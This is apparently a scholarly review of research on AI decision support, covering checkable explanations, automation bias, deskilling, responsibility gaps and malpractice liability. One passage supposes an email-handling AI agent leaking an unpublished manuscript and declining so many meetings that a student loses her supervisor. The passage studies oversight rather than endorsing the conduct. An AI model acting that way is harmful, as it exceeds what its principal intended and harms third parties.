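*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Its main example is a system that says whether a maze has a way through and draws the route. Solving a maze can take a long time, but anyone can quickly trace a route and see whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science are similarly hard to solve but easy to check. The check may only be able to confirm that a way through exists, since a bad route doesn't prove that there is no good one.

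Suppose someone has to find the route through 1,000 mazes. Alone, she takes a minute for each and gets 80% right. A system that is right 70% of the time draws a route on every maze, and she needs five seconds to check each route. She accepts the 700 correct routes and solves the other 300 mazes herself, getting 240 of them right if the system's mistakes are unrelated to how hard she finds a maze. In total she gets 940 right in about six and a half hours, compared with 800 in nearly 17 hours without the system.

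The route doesn't have to show how the system reached its answer. Someone who can check a route herself doesn't need to trust whatever produced it, so Durán and Jongsma's worry about trusting a second program doesn't apply.

Most explanations are harder to use. They typically list the features that influenced an output and how much each mattered, which doesn't let anyone check whether the output is right.

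Fok and Weld collected 29 comparisons from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation let people verify the system's answer in only five, and in all five the person and the system together did better than either alone. The pair also did better in three of the other 24, but it isn't clear that the explanation was the reason. Two of those three come from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), in which people judged the sentiment of texts and answered logic questions. In both, the pairs also did better than either alone when people saw only the system's answer and its confidence.

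The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations were checkable, after the results were published. All five successes also come from maze solving or question answering, so the kind of task may matter more than the explanation. Fok and Weld think most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

Their claim also seems slightly too strong. Nobody could verify whether Ms. Novak would repay a loan, but an explanation would still have exposed the mistake in her file. A list of weights might expose it too, but only if the list includes the particular facts and someone who knows them reads it.

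### Explanations that persuade

An explanation that people can't check may simply make advice more convincing. Fok and Weld cite several experiments in which adding an explanation raised people's trust, in one case regardless of how good the explanation was.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, measured the effect of explanations separately for right and wrong advice. They asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. In each of 15 cases, participants made a first choice, saw an AI system's suggestion, and then made a final choice. The system was right in 11 cases. Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw highlighting, a bar chart or a text showing which facts about the student had influenced the suggestion.

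People's accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about what the system would have scored alone. The next table shows how often people switched to the system's answer when it contradicted theirs.

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 48% | 34% |
| Text explanation, no experience with AI | 77% | 73% |
| Text explanation, some experience with AI | 51% | 37% |
| Bar chart, some experience with AI | 53% | 59% |

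To help people tell good advice from bad, an explanation has to widen the gap between the two columns. People without AI experience who saw the text explanation switched often when the system was right, but almost as often when it was wrong. People with AI experience who saw the bar chart switched slightly more often to wrong answers than to right ones. The individual figures are uncertain because the groups are small and the researchers planned this analysis only after seeing the data, but nothing in them suggests that any of the explanations helped much.

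One reason may be that people hardly read the explanations. In 45% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the system's suggestion and explanation. In one case, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants who saw it did not follow it. The system had agreed with everyone's first choice in that case, and participants generally spent about half as long on a suggestion that matched their own choice as on one that didn't. So an explanation is least likely to prevent a mistake that the person and the system share.

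Language models may make the problem worse, because they can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked on six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Physicians given suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those given error-free suggestions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which seems to report the same trial, adds that the errors were in three of the six cases and that the course had covered how to evaluate a model's output critically.

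Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the errors probably did more harm to those who read them than the difference between the groups suggests. But the trial compared good advice with bad and had no group without advice, so it doesn't show whether physicians with the flawed suggestions did worse than they would have done alone.

Help from a language model can reduce one kind of mistake but encourage the opposite kind. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, junior physicians used written reports to classify deposits in the arteries of the neck. Their most common mistake was putting a more advanced deposit in the less advanced category. With help from the model DeepSeek-R1, they made it 21 times, down from 88. But 33 of their 800 readings went from right to wrong, including 12 in which the physician made the reverse mistake.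 Most of the 33 were borderline cases, and some physicians might have changed their minds on a second look even without the model. Neither this study nor the ChatGPT trial compared a model's answers with and without its reasons, so both measure the effect of the advice as a whole.

### Evidence in place of a recommendation

Miller argues that systems should give evidence for and against each option rather than recommend one. He thinks a recommendation makes people fixate on one option and neglect the others, and that without one they have nothing to follow blindly. He compares the two kinds of system to friends named Bluster, who always tells you what to do, and Prudence, who never does.

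At one of Miller's talks, all but three of more than 100 people preferred Prudence, but his paper sets out a programme of research and doesn't test whether such a system improves decisions.

A system can influence people without recommending anything. In the sepsis experiment described earlier, a program that only named plans to avoid still steered participants away from good ones. A list of evidence could do the same by leaving things out. Like an explanation, the evidence also has to be checkable.

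Sivaraman and colleagues built several displays that come close to Miller's idea. On one, a physician selects a treatment plan for a patient with sepsis. She then sees the patient's estimated risk of needing a further drug under that plan, and how often similar patients received it. The researchers found that such information could lead physicians to consider alternatives or resolve contradictions in a case. Physicians' opinions of it depended partly on whether it added to what they already knew. But the best treatment for sepsis is often uncertain at the time of the decision, so it's hard to say whether these changes in physicians' thinking improve their decisions.

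### Judging before seeing the advice

Designers can also delay the recommendation until the person has given her own answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other methods meant to make people think harder about advice. Miller reports that the methods slightly reduced people's reliance on wrong advice but did not significantly improve their overall performance. Participants liked them less than ordinary explanations. People's preferences may therefore be a poor guide to what helps them, which is another reason not to rely on Miller's show of hands.

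Judging before seeing the advice can make people more attached to their own answers. Spillner and colleagues found that the longer people had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to abandon it. This prevents helpful switches as well as harmful ones.

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, a person who switched in 70% of the cases where only the system was right, and in 40% of those where only she was right, scored 888. Suppose making her own judgment first halves both rates. She then avoids 12 harmful switches but misses 56 helpful ones, so her score falls to 844. If the system were less accurate than she is, the same reluctance to switch could raise her score.

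The last block of the heart-sound experiment was an excellent test of whether judging first helps, because every switch to the system's answer in that block was harmful. Participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. With 24 people in each group, a gap of this size in a single block could be due to chance. But Schlicker and colleagues had predicted that judging first would help, and they found no sign that it did.

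### Asking a second person

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025), in *Five Degrees of Separation*, compared five arrangements using data from four medical tasks. In the least familiar one, a person judges the case without advice, and her answer stands if it matches the system's. If the answers differ, a second person decides, also without advice. This resembles Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement, except that the two people never talk to each other.

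| Share of right answers | Knee scans | Heart traces | Spine X-rays | Endoscopy videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| System alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Person sees the advice first | 84% | 82% | not tested | not tested |
| Person judges first | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Second person decides disagreements | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

In both tasks that compared the two arrangements, people did worse when they made a judgment before seeing the advice than when they saw the advice first. The comparison for knee scans is weaker, because each arrangement covered a different half of the scans and one half may have been harder. For heart traces, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two arrangements.

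Bringing in a second person gave the best result in three of the four tasks, but for spine X-rays its lead over judging first was too small to be significant. The endoscopy result is a little uncertain because the paper gives the system's accuracy as 80%, 82% and 84% in different places.

Cabitza and colleagues only simulated the second-person arrangement, by combining answers that participants had already given on their own. A real second reader would probably guess that the case had reached her because of a disagreement, and might read it differently.

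Much of the gain would come from having any second opinion. If another radiologist replaced the system for the knee scans, and each radiologist was right 76% of the time with independent errors, the majority of three would be right about 85% of the time, close to the 87% with the system. The system would mainly save work. Each scan needs about 1.3 human readings on average with the system, but would need about 2.4 with radiologists alone, because two would read every scan and a third would settle their disagreements.

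A second person is less useful if she is likely to be wrong too. In the heart-trace task, participants working alone were right only 54% of the time, and the second-person arrangement did worse than the system alone. Participants who saw the advice first did far better than either, getting 82% right. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that no arrangement is best everywhere, and recommend a pilot study before choosing one.

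### Loss of skill

Judging first may keep people in practice, a benefit that short experiments can't measure. Cabitza and colleagues suggest choosing it when another arrangement is only slightly more accurate, because they expect it to lower the risk of losing skill. They did not measure that risk.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a loss among doctors who perform colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel with a camera. According to Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*, four Polish centres began using AI regularly at the end of 2021. After that, doctors did examinations with or without AI at random. The study compared examinations without AI from before and after the change. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than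 2,000 colonoscopies.

The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Ynet's *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this 6-point fall. In an analysis that also included patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower after the change.

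A fall this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused it. Random assignment after the change should have made the patients examined without AI typical of that period, but it doesn't make them comparable with the patients from before. The doctors may have been busier in the later months, or the patients may have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture.

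In an interview in The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk say that the fall in detection rates in several centres and among most of the doctors points to a real change in behaviour. The results for individual doctors support this only weakly, because each doctor performed an average of only about 42 of the examinations in the first period and 34 in the second. With so few, a doctor's detection rate could easily move by 10 percentage points by chance, and about half of the doctors would do worse in the second period even if nothing had changed.

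If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have got used to waiting for the program's alerts and searched less carefully when it was off, rather than forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. The study ended in March 2022, only a few months after regular use began, which is a short time to lose a skill built up over 2,000 procedures. A reminder or a change of routine might correct less careful searching more easily than retraining would. Other endoscopists who started using a program kept up their detection rate in examinations without it, so a decline isn't inevitable.

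A loss of either skill or attention would also weaken oversight while the system is running, because doctors need both to catch its mistakes. The fall in Poland was discovered only because the centres still did some colonoscopies without AI. Other hospitals could do the same with a random share of their cases, which would keep doctors in practice and show whether they were getting worse. But the patients in those cases would go without whatever benefit the program brings.

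## Who is morally responsible for the outcome

Suppose a doctor has relied on a program for years and has become worse at finding growths without it. One day, she and the program both miss a growth. It seems unfair to put all the blame on her, because her hospital made the program part of her routine, but she signed the report.

Philosophers usually hold someone morally responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over what happened and knew enough about what she was doing. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, combines these conditions by describing a responsible person as one who knows the particular facts surrounding her action and can freely choose among suitable alternatives in light of them. Ignorance is not always an excuse. A doctor who didn't know that a program fails on blurred scans may still be responsible for a mistake if the warning was in a manual she should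 have read.

People also mean different things by "responsible". Someone who is to blame deserves resentment or censure, which normally requires that she did something wrong. Someone who is answerable owes an explanation of what she did and why. Someone with a duty to repair has to make up for the harm. Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, mention pet owners, whom people commonly hold responsible for damage their animals do, even if the owners couldn't have foreseen it. An owner may therefore have to pay for a visitor's stitches without being to blame for the bite.

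### Three kinds of harm

In the earlier example, the person and the system together got 920 of 1,000 cases right and 80 wrong. In 40 of the 80, they agreed and were both wrong. In 24, the person followed wrong advice, and in 16 she overruled right advice. She has a different excuse for each kind of mistake.

Suppose the doctor and the program both mistake a cancer for a harmless cyst. She could have known that some of their agreements are wrong, and she could have ordered a biopsy, but ordering one after every agreement would mean about 20 biopsies for each mistake she found. She is probably not to blame unless the case showed signs of being unusually hard, or she looked carelessly because she expected the program to catch her mistakes. As with any false confirmation, the program contributed to the harm only if its agreement stopped her from checking further.

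Suppose the program correctly flags the cancer and she overrules it. She can't say that nothing prompted her to look again. In the example she is right in only 27% of disagreements, so she needs a reason to think she is right in this one. If the scan was blurred and the program often fails on blurred scans, she made a reasonable decision that turned out badly. If she dismissed the flag out of habit, she is to blame, though the people who set the program to raise dozens of false alarms a day may share the blame for that habit.

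When a doctor gives up a right answer to follow a program's wrong advice, her best defence is that the program is usually right when they disagree. That defence fails if she ignored evidence against this particular output, such as a previous bleed she knew the program had no record of. It also depends on whether the program's reported accuracy is correct. If a developer carelessly gave a hospital a misleading figure, like the 96% in the heart-sound experiment, the developer would be more to blame than the doctors who believed it. Ji adds that a system can shift an operator's attention and confidence even while she remains responsible for the final decision.

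It would be inconsistent to praise a doctor for following the program when it is right and blame her when it is wrong, if she had equally good reasons both times. Some philosophers think luck affects blame, and many people judge a careless driver more harshly if he hits someone. But that driver was already at fault for being careless, whereas a bad outcome does not make a doctor blameworthy if she made the best decision available to her. Her patient may still deserve an explanation and compensation.

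### The responsibility gap

Matthias argues that machines will do some harm for which nobody is responsible.

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can predict its behaviour and has enough control over it.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets this condition. The operator is responsible while the machine works as its manual specifies, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.
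3. A learning machine changes its behaviour in response to its surroundings, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict or control it.
4. So it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for some of the harm it does.
5. Society won't give up learning machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

If the argument is right, there will be more and more harms for which no one is responsible, which Matthias calls the responsibility gap. One of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images when no senior pathologist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which led to more false alarms. A healthy patient who gets a false alarm may suffer financially and emotionally, but Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible if he did the best he could and the program's limits were known.

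This example is awkward for the argument because the programmer knew that some patients would get false alarms and chose to have more of them, even though he couldn't predict which patients. People can be responsible for a risk without knowing whom it will hurt, as a driver is when he speeds past a school. Matthias replies that a statistical fact is no guarantee against errors and so can't settle who is responsible. But if the programmer knew the rate of false alarms, he can at least be held responsible for choosing it, even without a guarantee.

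If that choice was reasonable, perhaps nobody is to blame for a particular false alarm. Harm without blame is not unusual. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who loses a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. No one is at fault, and society bears the loss. Matthias worries that learning machines will make such cases much more common, in places where victims expect someone to answer for what happened.

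Decision support leaves the decision to a person, but that doesn't close the responsibility gap if the person, even an expert, can't tell the program's errors from its correct answers. Matthias considers having a human expert check every diagnosis, but dismisses the idea because the machine is meant for places without experts, and nobody would need it if an expert were always available. He is wrong that an expert would make the machine unnecessary, since a program and a pathologist may make different mistakes. But he also observes that people can't supervise a machine that has better information than they do.

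His third premise is weaker for a program that stops learning before a hospital buys it. Even if nobody can follow its calculations, the developer and the hospital can test it on a few thousand cases and learn how it usually behaves.

### Looking further back

A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he hits someone, but he is still responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. Philosophers call this tracing. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) extends it to harms that involve several people and a machine.

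They discuss pilots whose aircraft have a collision-avoidance system. In a split-second emergency, a pilot normally defers to the system. Before he flies, he should check that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do, or have others check it for him. If the system later locks him into a collision, he may be responsible because he skipped the check. If he did check, but an engineer or inspector he reasonably relied on had not done their job, the responsibility traces back to them. Designers have a duty not to make such checks impossible or unduly difficult.

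The same reasoning applies to a doctor who follows a recommendation that ignored her patient's previous bleed. If the developer never listed the program's inputs, or the hospital bought it without asking for them, the doctor could not have known what was missing. Tracing is a good reply to Matthias when someone made an earlier mistake like this. But if the developer tested the program properly, the hospital chose it carefully and the doctor used it sensibly, tracing gives us nobody to blame.

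Another reply is that the overseer accepted her role knowing that the system would sometimes be wrong. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* for AI agents, which take many actions without asking for approval. For example, the head of a research group might let an agent handle her email. The agent might then send an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, or decline so many meetings that a student loses contact with her supervisor. The head of the group would have neither foreseen nor controlled either event.

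Baum and colleagues ask instead whether her instructions protected what her role required her to protect, such as confidentiality and the supervision of students, and whether she reviewed the agent's work and revised the instructions. They hold her answerable even if she wasn't at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions, and they call this strict moral answerability. Whoever deploys the system must also appoint a competent overseer, and whoever supplies it must make it possible to oversee. On this view, the problem is an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, and they think people can manage that abundance.

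This gives the student someone who owes her an explanation, which may be what she most wants. But it doesn't show that anyone deserves blame, so Matthias could accept the whole argument and still say that nobody can be blamed. The argument also works better for the head of the group, who chose the agent and wrote its instructions, than for a junior doctor who is given a new program to use and whose only precaution might be to complain. Accepting a role makes someone answerable only for what the role lets her find out and change. Baum and colleagues partly allow for this, since they say that merely going through the motions of oversight doesn't fulfil the duty, and that nobody should deploy a high-risk agent that people can't genuinely oversee.

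### Responsible institutions

Bleher and Braun consider a "digital tumor board", a program that scores possible treatments for breast cancer. If it gives a bad recommendation, patients could hold its developers, the company that sells it, the hospital or the doctor responsible. Bleher and Braun call this a diffusion of responsibility. With so many parties involved, each may assume another will act, as bystanders sometimes do in an emergency. They think a responsibility gap appears when people manage this diffusion badly, not as an inevitable result of using AI.

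The best argument for holding the hospital responsible is that it can detect patterns of error that none of its doctors can. One doctor doesn't see enough patients to discover that she and the program make the same mistake in 40 cases out of 1,000. A hospital can discover this by having some of the cases where they agree checked. It also has more control, since it chooses the program, decides how much time doctors get for each case, and can pay for the kind of second opinion Kempt and Nagel want. So when a doctor and the program make the same mistake, the hospital may meet both conditions for responsibility even though the doctor meets neither.

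A hospital can explain its choices, change them and compensate patients, so it can be answerable and repair harm even though it has no mind and can't feel guilt. Whether it can also deserve blame is a harder question, but the patient's compensation needn't wait for the answer. The practical danger is that nobody in the hospital acts because "the hospital" is responsible. Before a patient is harmed, the hospital should give someone the job of counting the shared errors.

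### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons often demand "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to say what this requires. They think having a person in the loop isn't enough, because she might only press a button whenever a light comes on, without the information or the options to do anything else.

They set two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts changed, its behaviour would change too. They describe a program that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background, because most of the wolf photos had snow. It gave good results on those photos, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

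A program's recommendations about blood thinners might be right for most patients and still fail in this way if they don't depend on the patient's history of bleeding. The condition applies to the people and the program together, so a doctor can make up for the program's failure by considering the history herself, but not if she always follows its recommendations.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably hold her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they haven't had enough training. Nobody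 meets the condition, so there is a responsibility gap even though people knew about the danger.

The same could easily happen in a hospital, if the developer knows about the blurred scans but the radiologist who signs the reports does not. Telling the radiologist would fix this and would take very little effort. The account is less helpful about whose reasons a system should follow when a patient, a doctor and an insurer want different things. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat that as a further moral question. Control doesn't guarantee good conduct either. A commander who deliberately uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may be in full control of it, which is why he is to blame.

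### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human operator can take the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the system's reputation. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open and cooling water was draining away, but the control room had no direct gauge of the reactor's water level. The operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full, and shut off the backup pumps because they thought there was too much water. The managers had ignored trouble with clogged filters, one of which set off the accident. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human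 error.

Elish finds the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so steep that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. News reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other planes.

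After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, that the car's own automatic braking didn't work in self-driving mode, and that the safety driver had been looking down.

The operators in these cases may still deserve some blame. Elish says that the Air France pilots should at first have had enough knowledge and time to recover, and that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. We have to work out how much control an operator had before calling her a moral crumple zone, or the label becomes an excuse for any operator who makes a mistake. Elish argues that public blame often falls on the operator before anyone has done this, and leaves out the people who designed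 the controls or put off the repairs.

She also describes a case where the operators didn't take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians saw an error message suggesting that the machine had delivered no dose, so they repeated it. By the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had already spent months on them and found the manufacturer at fault. This suggests waiting for an investigation before naming anyone responsible, though a single contrasting case is weak evidence.

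Elish studied how the public, mostly in America, perceives blame, and did not address legal liability. A doctor who overrules a program is still exposed to blame, because the hospital's computer records her name and when she rejected the alert. It probably has no record of the meeting, years earlier, where someone chose a setting that made most alerts false.

### A drone with fewer choices

An operator's sense of responsibility may also depend on how designers arrange her choices. In *Don't blame me*, 274 people each watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone. During each flight an alarm signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six actions appeared. Depending on the group, a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of them available and greyed out any others. Participants had seven seconds to choose one of the available actions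 or reject them all.

The right action was always available in the first nine flights. In the last flight, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience at least one. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

| | One available action | Two, four or six available actions |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions in the first nine flights | More than in any other group | No significant difference between groups |
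| Time to decide | Shorter than in any other group | No significant difference between groups |
| Felt responsibility for the crash | Lower than in any other group | No significant difference between groups |

The group with one action was more accurate by design, since these participants only had to click on the right answer. More surprisingly, people with two actions did no better than people with six. Perhaps the system mostly removed actions that people would have rejected anyway.

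People with two actions also felt about as responsible as people with six. The researchers conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening an overseer's sense of responsibility, as long as she keeps a meaningful choice. But the people with more than one action made more mistakes in the earlier flights, so they had probably crashed more drones through their own choices before the last flight. Those crashes could have made them feel more responsible, regardless of how many actions they had. A further experiment could test this by giving every group the same number of earlier crashes.

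The experiment can't show who was actually responsible. Nobody could have prevented the last crash, so the people with six actions had no more power over it than the people with one. If they felt more responsible, it was because they had made a choice, not because they could have avoided the crash. The people with one action may have judged their position more accurately.

Feeling responsible still matters, because someone who thinks the result has nothing to do with her may stop paying attention. The researchers measured this feeling only at the end, so they can't tell whether it affected how carefully people worked. Participants' written reasons suggest they stayed engaged throughout. But they were amateurs supervising a fictional drone, and professionals who could hurt someone might feel differently.

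Participants rated the AI system and its developer as about equally responsible for the crash. The researchers worry that people were treating the system as a moral agent and might wrongly assume that its recommendations take moral considerations into account. One questionnaire item is weak evidence for this, because "responsible" can simply mean "caused", as when people say that ice was responsible for a plane crash.

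The researchers' more important warning is about pseudo-choices. If two buttons are enough to make an operator feel responsible, a designer might add a second button that nobody could sensibly press. The researchers argue that this design makes oversight ineffective, that holding the operator responsible would be unreasonable, and that the design shouldn't satisfy legal requirements for human oversight. Because the operator might blame herself, she would also be unusually willing to serve as a crumple zone.

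The experiment gives some evidence that people see through an obvious pseudo-choice. All participants could reject every action, but this wouldn't have saved the drone, and they did it in fewer than 2% of decisions. Those offered only one action felt less responsible than the others, even though they could also reject it. But the researchers didn't test a more convincing pseudo-choice, such as a plausible treatment that is always worse than the recommended one. A hospital could look for such pseudo-choices by showing experienced doctors the options without the program's recommendation. If none would choose the alternative, offering it to the doctor on duty gives her no extra power to prevent harm.

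## How law and juries assign liability

A doctor can be morally blameless for a patient's injury and still lose a lawsuit, because courts apply a narrower test. In the United States and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, that the doctor breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. Such a breach is called negligence. Doctors almost always owe their patients a duty of care, so the dispute is usually about the breach and its effects.

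The standard of care is the level of care a doctor has to meet. Traditionally, it was whatever other doctors customarily did. In some American jurisdictions, it is now what a reasonable physician would have done in the circumstances. The two standards often require the same care, but a reasonable physician may depart from custom when a patient is unusual.

The two countries also differ in who decides. American juries hear experts hired by each side and choose between them. German judges usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case. AI makes the decision harder in both countries because it may recommend something that few doctors do yet.

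### Eight scenarios

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) worked out when American law would probably hold a physician who uses AI liable. They considered every combination of three facts: whether the system recommended standard care, whether its recommendation was right for the patient, and whether the physician followed it.

| System recommends | Advice is | Physician | Patient | Physician liable? |
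|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Right | Follows | Does well | No |
| Standard care | Right | Rejects | Comes to harm | Yes |
| Standard care | Wrong | Follows | Comes to harm | No |
| Standard care | Wrong | Rejects | Does well | No |
| Nonstandard care | Right | Follows | Does well | No |
| Nonstandard care | Right | Rejects | Comes to harm | No |
| Nonstandard care | Wrong | Follows | Comes to harm | Yes |
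| Nonstandard care | Wrong | Rejects | Does well | No |

The physician is liable only in the two rows where she departs from standard care and the patient is harmed. The system's advice does not affect her liability. She is not liable even in the sixth row, where she ignores correct advice and the patient is harmed as a result. A physician who cared only about lawsuits would therefore have no use for the advice and would always give standard care.

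According to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, Price and colleagues thought the legally safest way to use medical AI was to confirm decisions that physicians had already reached, which minimises its value. They also expected the law to change. HealthExec quotes their prediction that physicians will be able to cite a system's advice in defence of unusual treatment well before courts hold anyone liable for rejecting it.

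The scheme is still a prediction based on general principles of negligence, and courts have done little to confirm or refute it. There was essentially no case law on medical AI in 2019. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, September 2026) still gave the shortage of real negligence cases as a reason for studying hypothetical ones. Most malpractice claims settle out of court, and those that reach a trial can take years.

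### Following unusual advice

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested the prediction on potential jurors. In March 2020, American adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an approved AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose five times as large. The physician accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient was harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

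Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with American and German adults in 2023, and with German physicians in 2023 and 2024. They included physicians because medical experts have strong influence in German courts. The table gives average ratings after excluding some participants, mostly because they failed checks on whether they had read the story properly.

| System recommends | Physician | Americans, 2020 (1,356) | Americans, 2023 (1,202) | German adults (1,358) | German physicians (248) |
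|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepts | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard dose | Rejects | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Nonstandard dose | Accepts | 5.1 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Nonstandard dose | Rejects | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

Under Price and colleagues' scheme, the physicians in the two middle rows should be liable because they gave nonstandard care. But the Americans surveyed in 2020 rated a physician who gave the nonstandard dose on the system's advice (5.1) much higher than one who gave it against the system's advice (3.9), and slightly higher than one who gave the standard dose against the system's advice (4.6). So physicians were no safer from liability when they rejected unusual advice, and much less safe when they rejected ordinary advice.

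The repeat study found the same order among Americans, which Tacconelli and colleagues take as a sign that the pattern is stable. But rejecting standard advice lowered the rating by only 0.7 points in 2023, compared with 1.9 in 2020. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, or the two online samples may have differed.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that all three groups judged accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice about equally. This is less certain for the German physicians, because there were few of them. Their results are compatible with a gap of up to 0.67 points in favour of accepting nonstandard advice, almost as large as their gap for standard advice. They may think that a colleague is safer following the system.

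All the participants knew that the patient had come to harm, so when the physician in the story rejected the advice, they also knew that the advice had been right. Real jurors are in the same position, because a doctor who rejects wrong advice usually does no harm and isn't sued. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the doctor who scored 920 and beat the system stood firm in 52 disagreements and was right in 36 of them. Only the other 16 could lead to a lawsuit, and in each one a jury would see a doctor who had ignored a correct recommendation. To judge her fairly, the jurors would also need to hear about the 36 cases in which she was right to reject the advice.

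### Overruling a correct flag

In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues, 1,334 participants decided whether a radiologist who missed a brain bleed (652 participants) or a cancer (682) had met his duty of care. Some participants heard nothing about AI. Others learned that a program had also missed the abnormality or that it had flagged it, and some of these also learned how often the program made mistakes. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of each group that sided with the patient.

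| What participants learned | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI program | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The program missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The program missed it too, and 1% of the scans it passes are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The program flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The program flagged it, and half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A correct flag from the program raised the share of participants who sided with the patient by 17 percentage points for the bleed and 13 for the cancer. A program that made the same mistake as the radiologist did not significantly help him unless participants also learned that it rarely made such mistakes. Without error rates, the program's disagreement hurt the radiologist more than its agreement helped him.

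Bernstein suggests, in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, that people tend to think of AI as magic and become more sympathetic to radiologists once they learn that it makes mistakes. That is plausible, and would be a good reason to let juries hear the error rates. But the participants may have misunderstood one of the figures. If half of a program's flags are false alarms, the other half are real, so a flagged patient has a 50% chance of a brain bleed and a careful radiologist would look again very closely. Some participants may have heard "50%" and concluded that the program was no better than a coin toss, but a coin toss would pick out patients at random, and most of them would have no bleed.

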